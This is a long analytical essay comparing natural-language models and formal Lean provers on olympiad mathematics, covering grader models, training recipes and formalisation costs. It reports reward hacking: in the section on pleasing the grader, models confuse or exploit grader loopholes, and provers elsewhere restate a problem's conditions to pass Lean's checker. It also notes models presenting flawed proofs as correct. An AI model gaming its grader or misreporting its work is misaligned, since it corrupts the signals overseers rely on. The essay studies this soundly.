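Aristotle's result was announced nine days after the first prose gold, and Seed-Prover's silver four days after it. These gaps are poor measures of ability. The critic Mikhail Samin wrote that the companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed at a meeting on 16 July to wait until at least 28 July to announce. Google then got permission to announce earlier. Harmonic announced on 28 July, so the date doesn't show when Aristotle finished.

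The working conditions differed much more than the dates. The language models had nine hours in total for the six problems. Seed-Prover ran for three days, eight times as long, and needed four more days to match their score. People also rewrote the problems in Lean for Seed-Prover and Aristotle before they began. The comparison in hours is rough because none of the four companies published how many computers it used, and a system that runs a thousand attempts in parallel for four hours does far more computation than one that runs a single attempt for the same time.

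Gemini, which wrote its proofs in prose, also had help aimed at this contest. Google gave it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on how to approach olympiad questions. That is more like how a student prepares than like having the exam paper rewritten. OpenAI said its model was not specific to the IMO.

In posts collected in the same round-up, the Fields medallist Terence Tao explained why such details matter. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per problem, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets the six students work together, or hands in only the best of their six scripts. A team that might not reliably reach bronze under normal rules could then reliably win gold. The first two changes match what ByteDance did. The last two may match what happens inside a language model that, like Gemini, reasons along parallel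 lines and then picks one answer. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed in advance.

Before the contest, Myers and Buzzard proposed two conditions on the Lean forum for a fair test of prose proofs. The AI would have to choose for itself which attempt to submit, and coordinators who had marked the students' scripts would have to mark it. Google met the second condition but OpenAI did not, and Myers doubted that any of the 91 coordinators in Australia had seen OpenAI's scripts.

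OpenAI's proofs were also hard to read, written in half-sentences with much of the grammar missing. One forum member could not follow them and suspected that the mark would depend on how charitable the grader was. Jiang skimmed several and found the style efficient and fairly clear. Epoch AI's author later read the solutions and found the logic sound despite the odd phrasing. OpenAI published all five proofs on the day, so anyone who thought the graders were lenient could check them for gaps.

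Buzzard and Myers worried that each prover's team could choose how to write a problem in Lean, and could try several versions until one suited its system. Buzzard had emailed the organisers to suggest a single official translation but got no answer. ByteDance and Harmonic each used its own translation.

The president of the IMO, Gregor Dolinar, said at the close of the contest that the IMO could confirm that a proof was correct but could not validate any company's method, including the amount of computing and whether people had been involved. The scores are therefore reliable, but the conditions are known only from what each company chose to disclose. This matters less than it otherwise would for comparing the formal and natural-language approaches, because ByteDance volunteered the extra days and the hand translation against its own interest.

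### What public models scored

The two models that won gold with prose proofs were not available outside the companies that built them. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, ran public models on the same olympiad problems and had people grade the answers. None reached the 19 points needed for bronze. GPT-5, which OpenAI released some weeks after the contest, averaged 16.0 points, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 13.3, o3 with 7.0, o4-mini with 6.0, Grok 4 with 5.0 and DeepSeek's R1 with 2.9.

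Even these scores overstate how well the models do without help selecting their best work. For each answer, a model wrote 32 solutions and compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the graders saw only the winner. One grader found many of the raw solutions in a sample very weak, and estimated that without the tournament the models would have scored below 10%, or about four points. That would put the best general models at the bottom of Jiang's scale, below the 8 to 21 points Jiang had expected from them without such aids.

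*Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reported on 21 July that the public Gemini model solved five of the six problems correctly when taken through a sequence of prompted steps. The same model averaged 13.3 points in the MathArena test. Huang and Yang described their prompts as very general, but they built their procedure after the problems were out, an advantage that Google's and OpenAI's teams did not have.

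If their result holds for other olympiads, a public model in July 2025 already had most of the mathematical ability needed for gold, but lacked a procedure for producing good solutions reliably instead of occasionally. Epoch AI and Jiang would then have underrated the models they could already test, as well as the companies' unreleased ones.

### Scoring the 70% forecast

The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

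The score for the 70% forecast that AlphaProof would win gold depends on whether Aristotle's result counts. If it doesn't, the forecast failed and scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. If it does, on the grounds that Aristotle is the same sort of system, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is good.

The 70% forecast by Epoch AI's author was for AlphaProof alone, so counting Aristotle means scoring a forecast the author never made. The chance that at least one of several provers wins gold is higher than the chance for any one of them, and the author would presumably have given it a larger number. There is some case for counting Aristotle, because the author wrote that the discussion of AlphaProof broadly applied to any system built to generate formal proofs, but that remark concerned how to interpret a good result. Aristotle's unpublished running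 time is no reason to exclude it, since the author did not care whether a system took days over a problem.

Read literally, the 70% forecast never resolved, because it was conditional on Google releasing AlphaProof's results and Google published no AlphaProof score for 2025. Luong and Lockhart wrote only that the company continued to make progress on its formal systems.

The author acknowledged in a note that the condition caused another difficulty, because a company is more likely to publish a good result than a bad one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AlphaProof has a 70% chance of gold, and that Google would publish a gold 90% of the time but a lesser result only 30% of the time. Google then publishes a gold with probability 0.63 and a lesser result with probability 0.09, so the chance of gold given that it publishes anything is 0.63 / 0.72, or about 88%. The author suspected for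 this reason that the 70% was too low as a conditional forecast.

On the same numbers, the probability that AlphaProof reaches gold and Google stays silent is 0.07, and the probability that it falls short and Google stays silent is 0.21. If Google stays silent, the chance that AlphaProof reached gold is therefore 0.07 / 0.28, or 25%. Google's actual silence was weaker evidence against a gold, because Google already had a gold for natural-language proofs to announce and so had much less reason to publish a second one. Also, if Massot's informant was right, the AlphaProof team never meant to compete.

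The author's two forecasts about language models are easier to score. Two models solved at least three problems, so the 60% forecast for that result scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Both also solved problem 3, so the 5% forecast for that scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Much of this was due to the choice of problems, though. The author used "problem 3 or problem 6" as shorthand for a very hard problem, but problem 3 in 2025 was only medium. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated it 25 on his MOHS difficulty scale. Between 2000 and 2024, only one olympiad had five problems rated 25 or below. So someone who was sure that language models could solve every problem rated medium or easier, and nothing harder, would have given them about a 4% chance of solving five. The author's figures put the limit of the models' ability at roughly that level. But the author's 5%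 estimate also covered olympiads where problem 3 was easy and the rest of the paper was hard. Those must be more common, so the estimate was still somewhat too low.

Neither forecast put a probability on which kind of system would reach gold first. Both implied it would be a prover by giving AlphaProof much better chances, but a prover could reach gold as predicted and still not be first. For example, Jiang predicted 30 or more points for Google's internal model. It scored 35, but it was a language model writing prose, and Jiang's confidence had come from a prover's near-gold result.

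### Five accessible problems and a brutal one

Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (7 August 2025) that the golds revealed little about new AI capabilities. The five solved problems had MOHS difficulty ratings of 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15. The unsolved sixth had a 50, which only two other IMO problems had received since 2000. Any ability in the very wide range between "medium" and "brutal" would have produced this result.

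Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty at the USA olympiad in the spring, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. An Epoch AI article therefore concluded that language models had not shown they were equal to AlphaProof, because they had not faced a problem as hard as the hardest one it had solved. The same is true of Aristotle, which also had no problem of that difficulty to attempt in 2025.

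The author also went through the solutions one by one. The obvious approach works well on problems 3, 4 and 5, and the language models' proofs were much like human ones. In problem 3, for instance, a condition holds for every pair of positive integers, and substituting primes into it produces most of the proof. Problem 2 was a long geometry calculation. Problem 1, about covering a triangle of points with lines, was the only one where the models' proofs looked clumsy. A person can see that one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Chen's solution covers the removal in about a sentence, while Google's and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs of algebra.

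The author did credit the models with reliability. They had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in five long proofs. No program can check such proofs, but experts agree on what makes one valid. The author had hoped for creative problem-solving and considered this a modest gain by comparison.

That ranking makes sense for judging the limits of AI mathematics, but it undersells the result as a comparison between formal provers and natural-language models. When van Doorn and Buzzard said in April that a trusted verifier was necessary, they were complaining about confident proofs with holes in them, not a lack of creativity. A system with no verifier then produced five complete proofs, which answered that complaint, at least for problems of medium difficulty.

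The 2025 contest could not settle anything about harder problems. It had no problem with a difficulty rating between 25 (problem 3) and 50 (problem 6), and AlphaProof's best result was on a problem rated in that range.

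## The case for natural-language models: learning from an imperfect grader

In July 2025 two companies had models that could write five complete olympiad proofs without a proof checker, and neither has published how it trained them. Other groups have since published methods that reach the same score on the same problems. All of these methods depend on a grader model, the component that people on the Lean forum distrusted in April.

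### Why prose could be the better bet

A model that works in prose can learn from all written mathematics without a translator to put it into formal language, and it can also learn from material unrelated to mathematics. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three researchers behind OpenAI's result, Alexander Wei said they chose prose because people can approach much more of the world with informal reasoning than they can formalize. Noam Brown had spent years on programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy, and did not want to spend years on another system that could do only one thing.

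General skill carries over into proofs, up to a point. The clearest measurements come from SU-01, a fairly small model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested it on IMO-ProofBench after each stage of training. The benchmark has 60 olympiad-style problems, half basic and half advanced, and solutions earn marks for the whole argument. One training stage used problems with a final answer and rewarded only getting that answer right. It raised the score from 57.6% to 76.7% on the basic half and from 14.8% to 25.2% on the advanced half.

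So a model can become fairly good at proofs before anyone rewards it for a proof, a possibility the argument for formal provers had left out. But SU-01 was first trained to imitate 338,000 worked examples by a stronger model, many of them proofs or corrections of proofs. Li and colleagues started from a model without such preparation, which got 69% on olympiad questions with short answers and only 6% on the advanced proofs.

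To improve further, a model needs a reward for proofs. Developers hope that checking a proof is easier than finding one. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, Dang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give the intuition that a reader only has to see whether each line follows from the earlier ones, so a model should be better at grading than at solving, even when it grades its own work. If its grades are usually right, developers can have it grade a proof several times and trust the verdicts that agree.

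### What a fallible grader is worth

When most of a model's attempts are wrong, even a fairly accurate grader can accept more wrong proofs than correct ones. Suppose that 5% of attempts at a problem are correct, and that the grader accepts 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 450 of the 500 correct proofs and 475 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so about 49% of the proofs it accepts are correct.

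A second grader with the same error rates then reads those 925 proofs. If its mistakes are independent of the first grader's, it accepts 405 of the correct proofs and about 24 of the wrong ones, so 94% of the proofs it accepts are correct. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it accepts all 925 and the share of correct proofs stays at 49%.

| Attempts that are correct | One check | Two independent checks | Two checks with identical mistakes | Proof checker |
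|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 94% | 49% | 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% | 15% | 100% |

*Share of accepted proofs that are correct (illustrative figures).*

The grader is 90/5 = 18 times as likely to accept a correct proof as a wrong one, so each independent check a proof passes multiplies the odds that it is correct by 18. When 5% of attempts are correct, the odds start at 1 to 19. Passing one check raises them to 18 to 19, and passing two raises them to 324 to 19. Even if only one attempt in a million were correct, 97% of the proofs that passed six independent checks would be correct.

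A proof checker gives 100% every time, provided the formal statement is right. Its advantage over a single grader therefore grows with difficulty, from 51 percentage points in the first row to 85 in the second. Extra checks close most of that gap only if the graders make their mistakes independently, and much of the disagreement about natural-language proofs is over whether they do.

A grader can make more errors in training than in choosing which proof to submit, because training errors average out over many attempts, as they do in Go, unless they always favor the same kind of wrong proof.

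### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI has said more about its aims than its method. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* quotes Wei crediting general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing while the model answers. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Wei said the ideas had come together about six months earlier. The first encouraging sign was progress on tasks with hard-to-verify results, whereas earlier reinforcement learning had mostly needed answers that a program could check. The model reasoned for hours, and OpenAI also ran several agents in parallel. Brown said the team probably couldn't go into much detail about how it did this.

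According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks*, Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. The article also lists details that the critic Gary Marcus wanted and OpenAI had not revealed, including how the model differed from its predecessors, what each problem cost and what data went into training. The largest omission for the comparison with formal provers is the source of the reward. Rewarding hard-to-verify work suggests some kind of grader model, but the OpenAI team did not describe one.

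Google disclosed slightly more. Luong and Lockhart wrote that the company had trained this version of Gemini with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data from multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. The model could also follow several lines of reasoning in parallel and combine them before answering. They also did not say what scored the proofs in training.

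*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google, introduces IMO-ProofBench and says it played a crucial role in the gold. While preparing for the olympiad, Google had human experts mark proofs by many of its internal models, and it published 1,000 of these marked proofs as a test for graders. The team also built an automatic grader by giving the public Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. The paper presents all of this as a way to measure models and does not say whether any of it supplied training rewards.

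A thousand marked proofs are enough to test whether a grader model is any good, but far too few to train a prover directly, which is why Terence Tao had said in June that nobody could hire enough human graders.

### How DeepSeek trained a prover and its grader

The most detailed published method comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) took Google's olympiad gold as evidence that a language model could verify complex proofs, and tried to build one that did.

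DeepSeek built the grader first. It collected 17,503 problems from an online archive of contests, had one of its existing models write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete proof got 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. DeepSeek then trained a model to list a proof's faults and score the proof. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's score and s′ is the model's.

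This reward has a loophole. A grader that correctly gives a flawed proof 0 earns full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. So mathematicians also scored the written criticisms, and DeepSeek used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether a criticism is real and justifies the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's verdict. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, both quality figures came from the meta-verifier, which the grader had been trained to satisfy.

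Next came the prover, whose reward was the grader's score. Shao and colleagues noticed that a prover asked to assess its own proof in the same answer tended to call it correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. They therefore required every answer to contain a proof followed by a self-assessment, and used this reward:

reward = 0.76 × (grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

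The self-assessment scores well if it predicts the grader's score and the meta-verifier finds its reasons sound. If the reasons are always sound, a correct proof that the prover rates 1 earns the full reward of 1, a worthless proof rated 1 earns nothing, and a worthless proof rated 0 earns 0.24. The prover therefore gets some reward for admitting failure, though much less than for succeeding. The models that presented flawed proofs as correct on the USA olympiad in spring 2025 had learned largely from rewards for final answers, which give no credit for admitting a gap.

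As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the grader needs new examples to keep up. DeepSeek produced these automatically. The grader writes many independent criticisms of each new proof, and the meta-verifier votes several times on each criticism. If it upholds enough of the harshest criticisms, the proof gets their score as its label. If it upholds none, the proof gets 1. Unclear cases go to a human or are thrown away. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments when they checked.

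At a contest, the finished model writes 64 proofs of each problem and checks each proof 64 times. It then takes the 64 best proofs, pairs each separately with eight of the criticisms from those checks, and writes a new proof from each pair. This repeats for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, according to the experts who marked its proofs, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student scored 90. The paper came out months after both contests, when solutions were already public, so these scores are weaker evidence than results produced during the contests. The full procedure is also expensive, allowing for more than $3,000 of computing per problem by Dang and colleagues' estimate.

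### Check, repair and try again

A grader can help even without further training. The later version of *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) explains why one attempt by the public Gemini 2.5 Pro was not enough. The model could use at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning per request, and it almost always reached that limit on an olympiad problem.

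Their procedure spreads the work over many requests. The model drafts a solution, then gets a fresh allowance to improve it. In another request, it acts as a strict grader and writes a report that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification. In an optional further request, it removes unfounded complaints from the report. The model then repairs the proof, and the grading starts again. The procedure accepts a proof only when it passes five checks.

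With this procedure, Gemini, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. The MathArena team then tested it with Gemini on a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang had released their code. Gemini scored 94.5% with the procedure and 57.7% without it, so the prompts also help on problems they were not built around.

The open recipes of 2026 combine this kind of loop with training like DeepSeek's. SU-01's last stage of training, with DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader, raised its score on advanced proofs from 25.2% to 38.1%. It answers using a loop modelled on Huang and Yang's. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a much smaller model, with four billion parameters, that learned from DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs and then from a grader with marking schemes. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) notes that the model's gain from repeated attempts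 took about 22 times as many tokens.

| Model | Test | Without the loop | With the loop | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | IMO 2025 | 31.6% (best of 32 attempts) | Five of six problems | Huang and Yang |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | IMO-ProofBench, advanced half | 17.6% | 24.8% | Luong and colleagues |
| SU-01 | IMO 2025 | 21 of 42 points | 35 of 42 points | Li and colleagues |
| SU-01 | USA olympiad 2026 | 15 of 42 points | 35 of 42 points | Li and colleagues |
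| QED-Nano | IMO-ProofBench, all problems | 40.0% | 56.9% | *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* |

SU-01's 35 points at the 2026 USA olympiad equalled the best score among 340 students. Li and colleagues used automatic marking for the single attempts and human experts for the final proofs. Model graders tend to be generous, so the gain from single attempts to final proofs was probably larger than the scores suggest.

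The strongest evidence since 2025 for the natural-language route is an official result on new problems, obtained with a published method. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) entered a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 2026 IMO and describe it in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. The IMO's graders gave the system 30 points, one more than the gold cutoff. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6.

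Three versions of the model together wrote 384 proofs of each problem. One version was the public release. NVIDIA had trained the second to imitate proofs, gradings and repairs, and the third with a grader's rewards, following DeepSeek's design. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments. Otherwise the system sent the best proofs back for repair along with the criticisms. It found its four full-credit proofs within 76 minutes, and the whole run used about 4,800 hours of computing on NVIDIA's GB200 chips.

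On 30 practice problems worth 210 points, the version trained with rewards collected 47 points from accepted proofs after one round and 152 after eight. Extra attempts without repair helped much less. Doubling that version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the score of its best proofs from 135 to 139. Spending about the same number of tokens on 64 attempts by the version trained through imitation instead raised it to 159, because each version could solve problems that the other could not.

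### Learning to please the grader

A model trained to win a grader's approval may find ways to get it without a proof. Li and colleagues expected this, so before grading they replaced any answer that contained stray formatting codes or severe repetition, to keep SU-01 from earning rewards by confusing the grader.

Huang and Yang's loop shows the problem in a purer form because it involves no training. On the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, it scored only seven percentage points higher than Gemini alone and far below the 65.7% of Google's gold-winning model. Yet for 28 of the 30 problems, the loop's own grader gave a solution full marks five times, and Dang and colleagues report that most of those solutions were completely wrong.

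One case was traced to a loophole in the grader. One solution included an open statement that it was incomplete, along with a list of two partial results it had proved. The grader accepted it in six of 20 runs, apparently because it checked only whether the partial results were true. When the statement was deleted, the grader rejected the solution in all 20 runs.

Dang and colleagues call the general problem a "cognitive well". The solver revises its proof in response to the grader's objections until none remain, and any errors left in the proof are ones the grader can't detect. To address this, they take the doubtful claim on which a stalled proof depends and give it to a fresh copy of the model as a separate problem, without revealing where it came from. Another copy tries to prove the opposite. If the opposite turns out to be true, the solver has a reason to abandon the approach.

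With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this procedure scored 55% on the advanced problems. Without the extracted claims it scored 34.3%, even though it could use as much computing as the full version used on its hardest problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full procedure scored 87.6% and cost about $9 per problem. An automatic grader gave these scores, but human experts who marked two complete runs with earlier Gemini models largely agreed with it. So the wells are a real weakness of simple loops, but better design can avoid many of them.

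They also found that the grader that best matched human marks was not the best one to use inside a loop. A stricter grader agreed with the human marks much less often, but accepted only 17% of bad proofs, compared with 32% for Google's automatic grader. Rejecting a good proof only adds another round to the search, while accepting a bad one ends it. A grader can therefore be good enough for a loop even if it often disagrees with human marks, as long as its errors are mostly rejections.

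### Graders that miss what provers miss

Real graders are weaker than the invented one. The strict grader accepted 74% of good proofs and was about four times as likely to accept a good proof as a bad one, compared with 18 times for the invented grader. If 5% of attempts were correct, only about 18% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. The test proofs came from hard problems, and Google had chosen them to include many near misses, so a grader would do better on an ordinary mixture.

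Model graders also do worse than people. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to USA olympiad problems and compared 20 models with human experts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, two experts agreed with each other at 0.76, and no model agreed with the experts that well. Even the experts gave identical marks to only 58% of the solutions. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, found that model graders often gave partial credit to sound mathematics that had nothing to do with the question.

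Weak graders would matter less if their mistakes were independent, and the Moshkov team's figures allow a rough test of whether they are. The team took 300 proofs from its practice run and treated the verdict of three outside models as the truth. NVIDIA's imitation-trained version wrongly accepted eight of the proofs. The public version accepted about a third of all the wrong proofs in the set, so if its mistakes were independent, it should have accepted two or three of those eight, but it accepted six. The version trained with rewards accepted about an eighth of all the wrong proofs, so it should have accepted one of the eight, but it accepted two.

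These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the overlap depends heavily on the choice of graders. The pair that NVIDIA chose accepted 1.1% of wrong proofs and 19% of correct ones, so a correct proof was about 17 times as likely to pass, close to the ratio in the invented example. But this required 16 judgments per proof and rejected about four out of five correct proofs.

One of the two wrong proofs that got past this pair relied on rearranging the columns of a grid in a way the problem did not allow. All three versions of Nemotron gave it full marks eight times out of eight, so more judgments from them would not have helped. SU-01's failed answer to problem 6 of the 2025 IMO contained the same kind of mistake. Both teams had trained on examples written by DeepSeek models, which may be one reason for the resemblance, though it may also just be a tempting mistake.

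The clearest case of a shared blind spot comes from the 2026 olympiad. At the end of the contest, the system's own graders scored its six solutions at about 32 points. The team later had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 mark them as a jury, which also gave about 32. The official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, the hardest two, where models from four different companies had given too much credit to proofs that earned a single point.

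Hard problems favor a proof checker most. Few attempts at them are correct, so a grader needs several independent checks to find those few, but different graders also seem most likely to make the same errors on these problems. These difficulties did not prevent the system from earning full marks on four problems. A gold medal requires solving mostly easier problems, and fallible graders were good enough for the system to win one.

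### Whether formal proofs helped to train the winners

Formal provers may have contributed to the natural-language models. On the day of Google's announcement, a user called Opt noticed that the acknowledgements included people from the AlphaProof team, and wondered in a Lean forum thread (Asher, *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal*, 2025) whether Google had used Lean to train its natural-language grader.

That was speculation, but the two teams did overlap. Edward Lockhart, who helped lead the 2025 project, is an author of the *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, as are four of that project's listed contributors: Lei Yu, Miklós Horváth, Aja Huang and Goran Žužić. Formal proofs could also plausibly have helped. Google could have had a model rewrite AlphaProof's checked proofs in prose, producing many arguments very likely to be correct. It could have deliberately introduced errors into some of them to give a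 grader both correct and incorrect examples. Either method would supply training labels without human markers.

Luong and Lockhart call the 2025 approach "based purely on natural language", but they also mention theorem-proving data, which could mean formal proofs, prose proofs or both. OpenAI said that its model used no tools during the contest, but this does not establish what data it was trained on. Asher took OpenAI's result to show that a model could learn without verifiable rewards, but acknowledged that this was only an outsider's impression.

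Whether or not Google and OpenAI used a proof checker in training, later systems show that one is not essential. The published training steps for DeepSeekMath-V2 and SU-01 use human marks, final answers and grader models, but no proof checker, and both systems reached 35 points on the 2025 problems. However, both started later, from stronger models whose training data is only partly public. If Google did train its grader on checked proofs, the first natural-language gold was partly a success for formal verification as a source of training data.

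## What working in a formal language costs

A proof checker never rewards a wrong proof, which no grader model can guarantee. But a prover has to write every step in Lean, which is harder than writing the same argument in prose. Provers have little Lean text to learn from, and Mathlib lacks definitions that olympiad problems need. Many problems also ask for an answer, which must be written into the theorem before it can be proved, and formal proofs are long. Supporters and critics of formal provers disagree mainly about whether the perfect reward is worth the extra work.

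### Little Lean to learn from

Formal proofs are scarce compared with other training text. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* paper on AlphaProof, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report that they trained its language model first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical writing, then on the human proofs in Mathlib. Those proofs came to about 5 million tokens, or one for every 60,000 of the general text. A natural-language model can learn to write proofs from the large collection, but a prover has to learn the details of Lean mostly from the small one.

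The team made up for the shortage with machine-translated exercises, but first had to build the translator. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and the team trained a Gemini model on them. The model then translated problems that already had an expert translation, and a low-powered AlphaProof tried to prove the two versions equivalent. Translations that passed became new training examples, and the collection grew to about 70,000.

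Translating the 80 million exercises took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), more than the main training on them, which took about 80,000.

The translator was also much better at algebra than combinatorics. Given one try at each of 50 IMO problems, it translated 81% of the algebra problems correctly but only 33% of the combinatorics. AlphaProof showed the same pattern, solving 73% of past IMO algebra problems and 20% of the combinatorics with its largest computing budget. A mistranslated problem still works as an exercise, but it may not resemble an olympiad problem, so AlphaProof probably had less useful practice in combinatorics. This can only be part of the explanation, because even experts find combinatorics hard to write in Lean.

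### Missing definitions

Stating a problem in Lean requires definitions for the things it mentions. While Google DeepMind was building AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked some school geometry, including the incircle (the circle that touches all three sides of a triangle). Hubert and colleagues found many geometry questions "impractical to even state", and left geometry out of the 258 past IMO problems in their test set.

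Google DeepMind, ByteDance and Harmonic all sent geometry to a separate program instead. *Seed-Prover* describes ByteDance's program, which represents a diagram in its own small language of ruler-and-compass constructions. The program applies its rules to the known facts until they yield nothing new. If it still hasn't proved the goal, a language model suggests an extra point or circle, and the program starts deducing again. ByteDance trained this model on 230 million geometry problems, which it generated automatically in about a week.

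These programs run quickly, but their developers need a second language, a second prover and a second set of training data for one type of problem, whereas the natural-language models needed nothing extra. The developers could not skip geometry, because without it Seed-Prover and Aristotle would have solved four problems in 2025, worth 28 points, seven short of gold.

Combinatorics has a different difficulty, because contest problems often use objects made up for the occasion, which no library can define in advance. For example, experts tried to state the 2024 problem about a snail and hidden monsters in Lean as soon as the contest released it, and had not succeeded by the end of the first day. AlphaProof never solved it. Seed-Prover solved 72 of 85 past IMO problems in algebra and 7 of 14 in combinatorics.

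### Finding the answer before there is a theorem

Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO concerns a family of functions on the rational numbers. Contestants had to find the smallest number c such that, for every function f in the family, the sum f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r varies. The answer is 2. As with the snail problem, the formal statement has to contain the answer before a prover can begin.

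Gemini generated 500 candidate answers to each problem for AlphaProof. With up to ten minutes per candidate, AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

The difference is in how hard it is to refute a wrong answer. Problems 1 and 2 ask for all the numbers, or pairs of numbers, with some property, and a single counterexample usually refutes a wrong list. In problem 6, refuting the answer 3 means proving that no function produces more than two values, which is the hard half of the problem. Refuting the answer 1 means finding an unusual function that produces two values, which is most of the other half. AlphaProof could therefore rule out hardly any wrong answers without solving part of the problem. Many of the 500 guesses were presumably duplicates, which would have left fewer wrong answers to deal with.

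Olympiad problems often ask contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, noted that all five non-geometry problems that year asked contestants to determine something. Myers's Lean versions leave both the answer and the proof for the prover to fill in.

The gap left for the answer in a formal statement creates a loophole. If a problem asks for all numbers with some property, a prover can answer "the set of all numbers with that property". This is useless, but it is true and easy to prove, so Lean will accept it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Discover and Prove*, found provers copying a problem's conditions into the answer in this way and had to remove those proofs by hand. For these problems, a person or a grader model still has to judge whether the answer solves the problem or only restates it.

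Liu and colleagues also measured how much it helps to find the answer in prose. They tested a public prover on 244 problems, most of which asked for an answer. It solved 57 when it had to find the answers itself, and 201 when a natural-language model found them first and wrote them into the Lean statements. That is nearly as many as the 215 it had solved in an earlier test with the correct answers supplied.

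Harder problems showed a much larger gap between answers and proofs. On 340 questions from the Putnam competition, the prose model answered 293 (86%) correctly, but the combined system produced formal proofs for only 19. These numbers are not directly comparable, since a model can guess an answer without being able to prove it. The prover was also fairly small and made 32 attempts per problem. Even when given the answers, it had solved only 43 of the full set of 660 Putnam problems, so its main difficulty was writing the proofs.

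### Two paragraphs, two thousand lines

One problem from the 2025 Putnam shows how long formal proofs can get. Each arrangement of the numbers 1 to n has a pattern of ups and downs, depending on whether each number is larger or smaller than the one before it. The task is to find which patterns are shared by the most arrangements. The natural approach is to cut the arrangement at its largest or smallest number and count the possibilities for the two pieces separately.

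Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), a commentary by the company behind the formal prover AxiomProver, says that a person could sketch this argument in a couple of paragraphs. AxiomProver found the same idea, but its Lean proof ran to 2,054 lines and took 518 minutes, longer than the six hours students get for the whole exam. Readers of a prose proof supply many small facts for themselves, such as what happens when the largest number comes first and one of the pieces is empty, but in Lean the prover has to prove each fact. Axiom says the file could be shorter, but even if a careful prose proof took fifty lines, the Lean proof would be about forty times as long.

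Formal proof can also make an easy argument hard. The natural approach to problem 1 of the 2025 IMO used the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture. According to *Aristotle*, this fact is awkward to state and prove in Lean, and Harmonic's prover found a more algebraic argument that avoided it. ByteDance found that some of the hardest problems for Seed-Prover in miniF2F were American school contest questions that are fairly simple in prose. They needed facts about the roots of polynomials that are awkward to use in Lean.

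The usual measure of this overhead is the de Bruijn factor, the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the prose original. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI mathematics, reports common estimates of 5 to 10. The factor depends heavily on what the library already contains. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes 4 as typical, but its own formal proof was slightly shorter than the prose original, because earlier work had supplied the background theory and Isabelle's automation filled in many steps.

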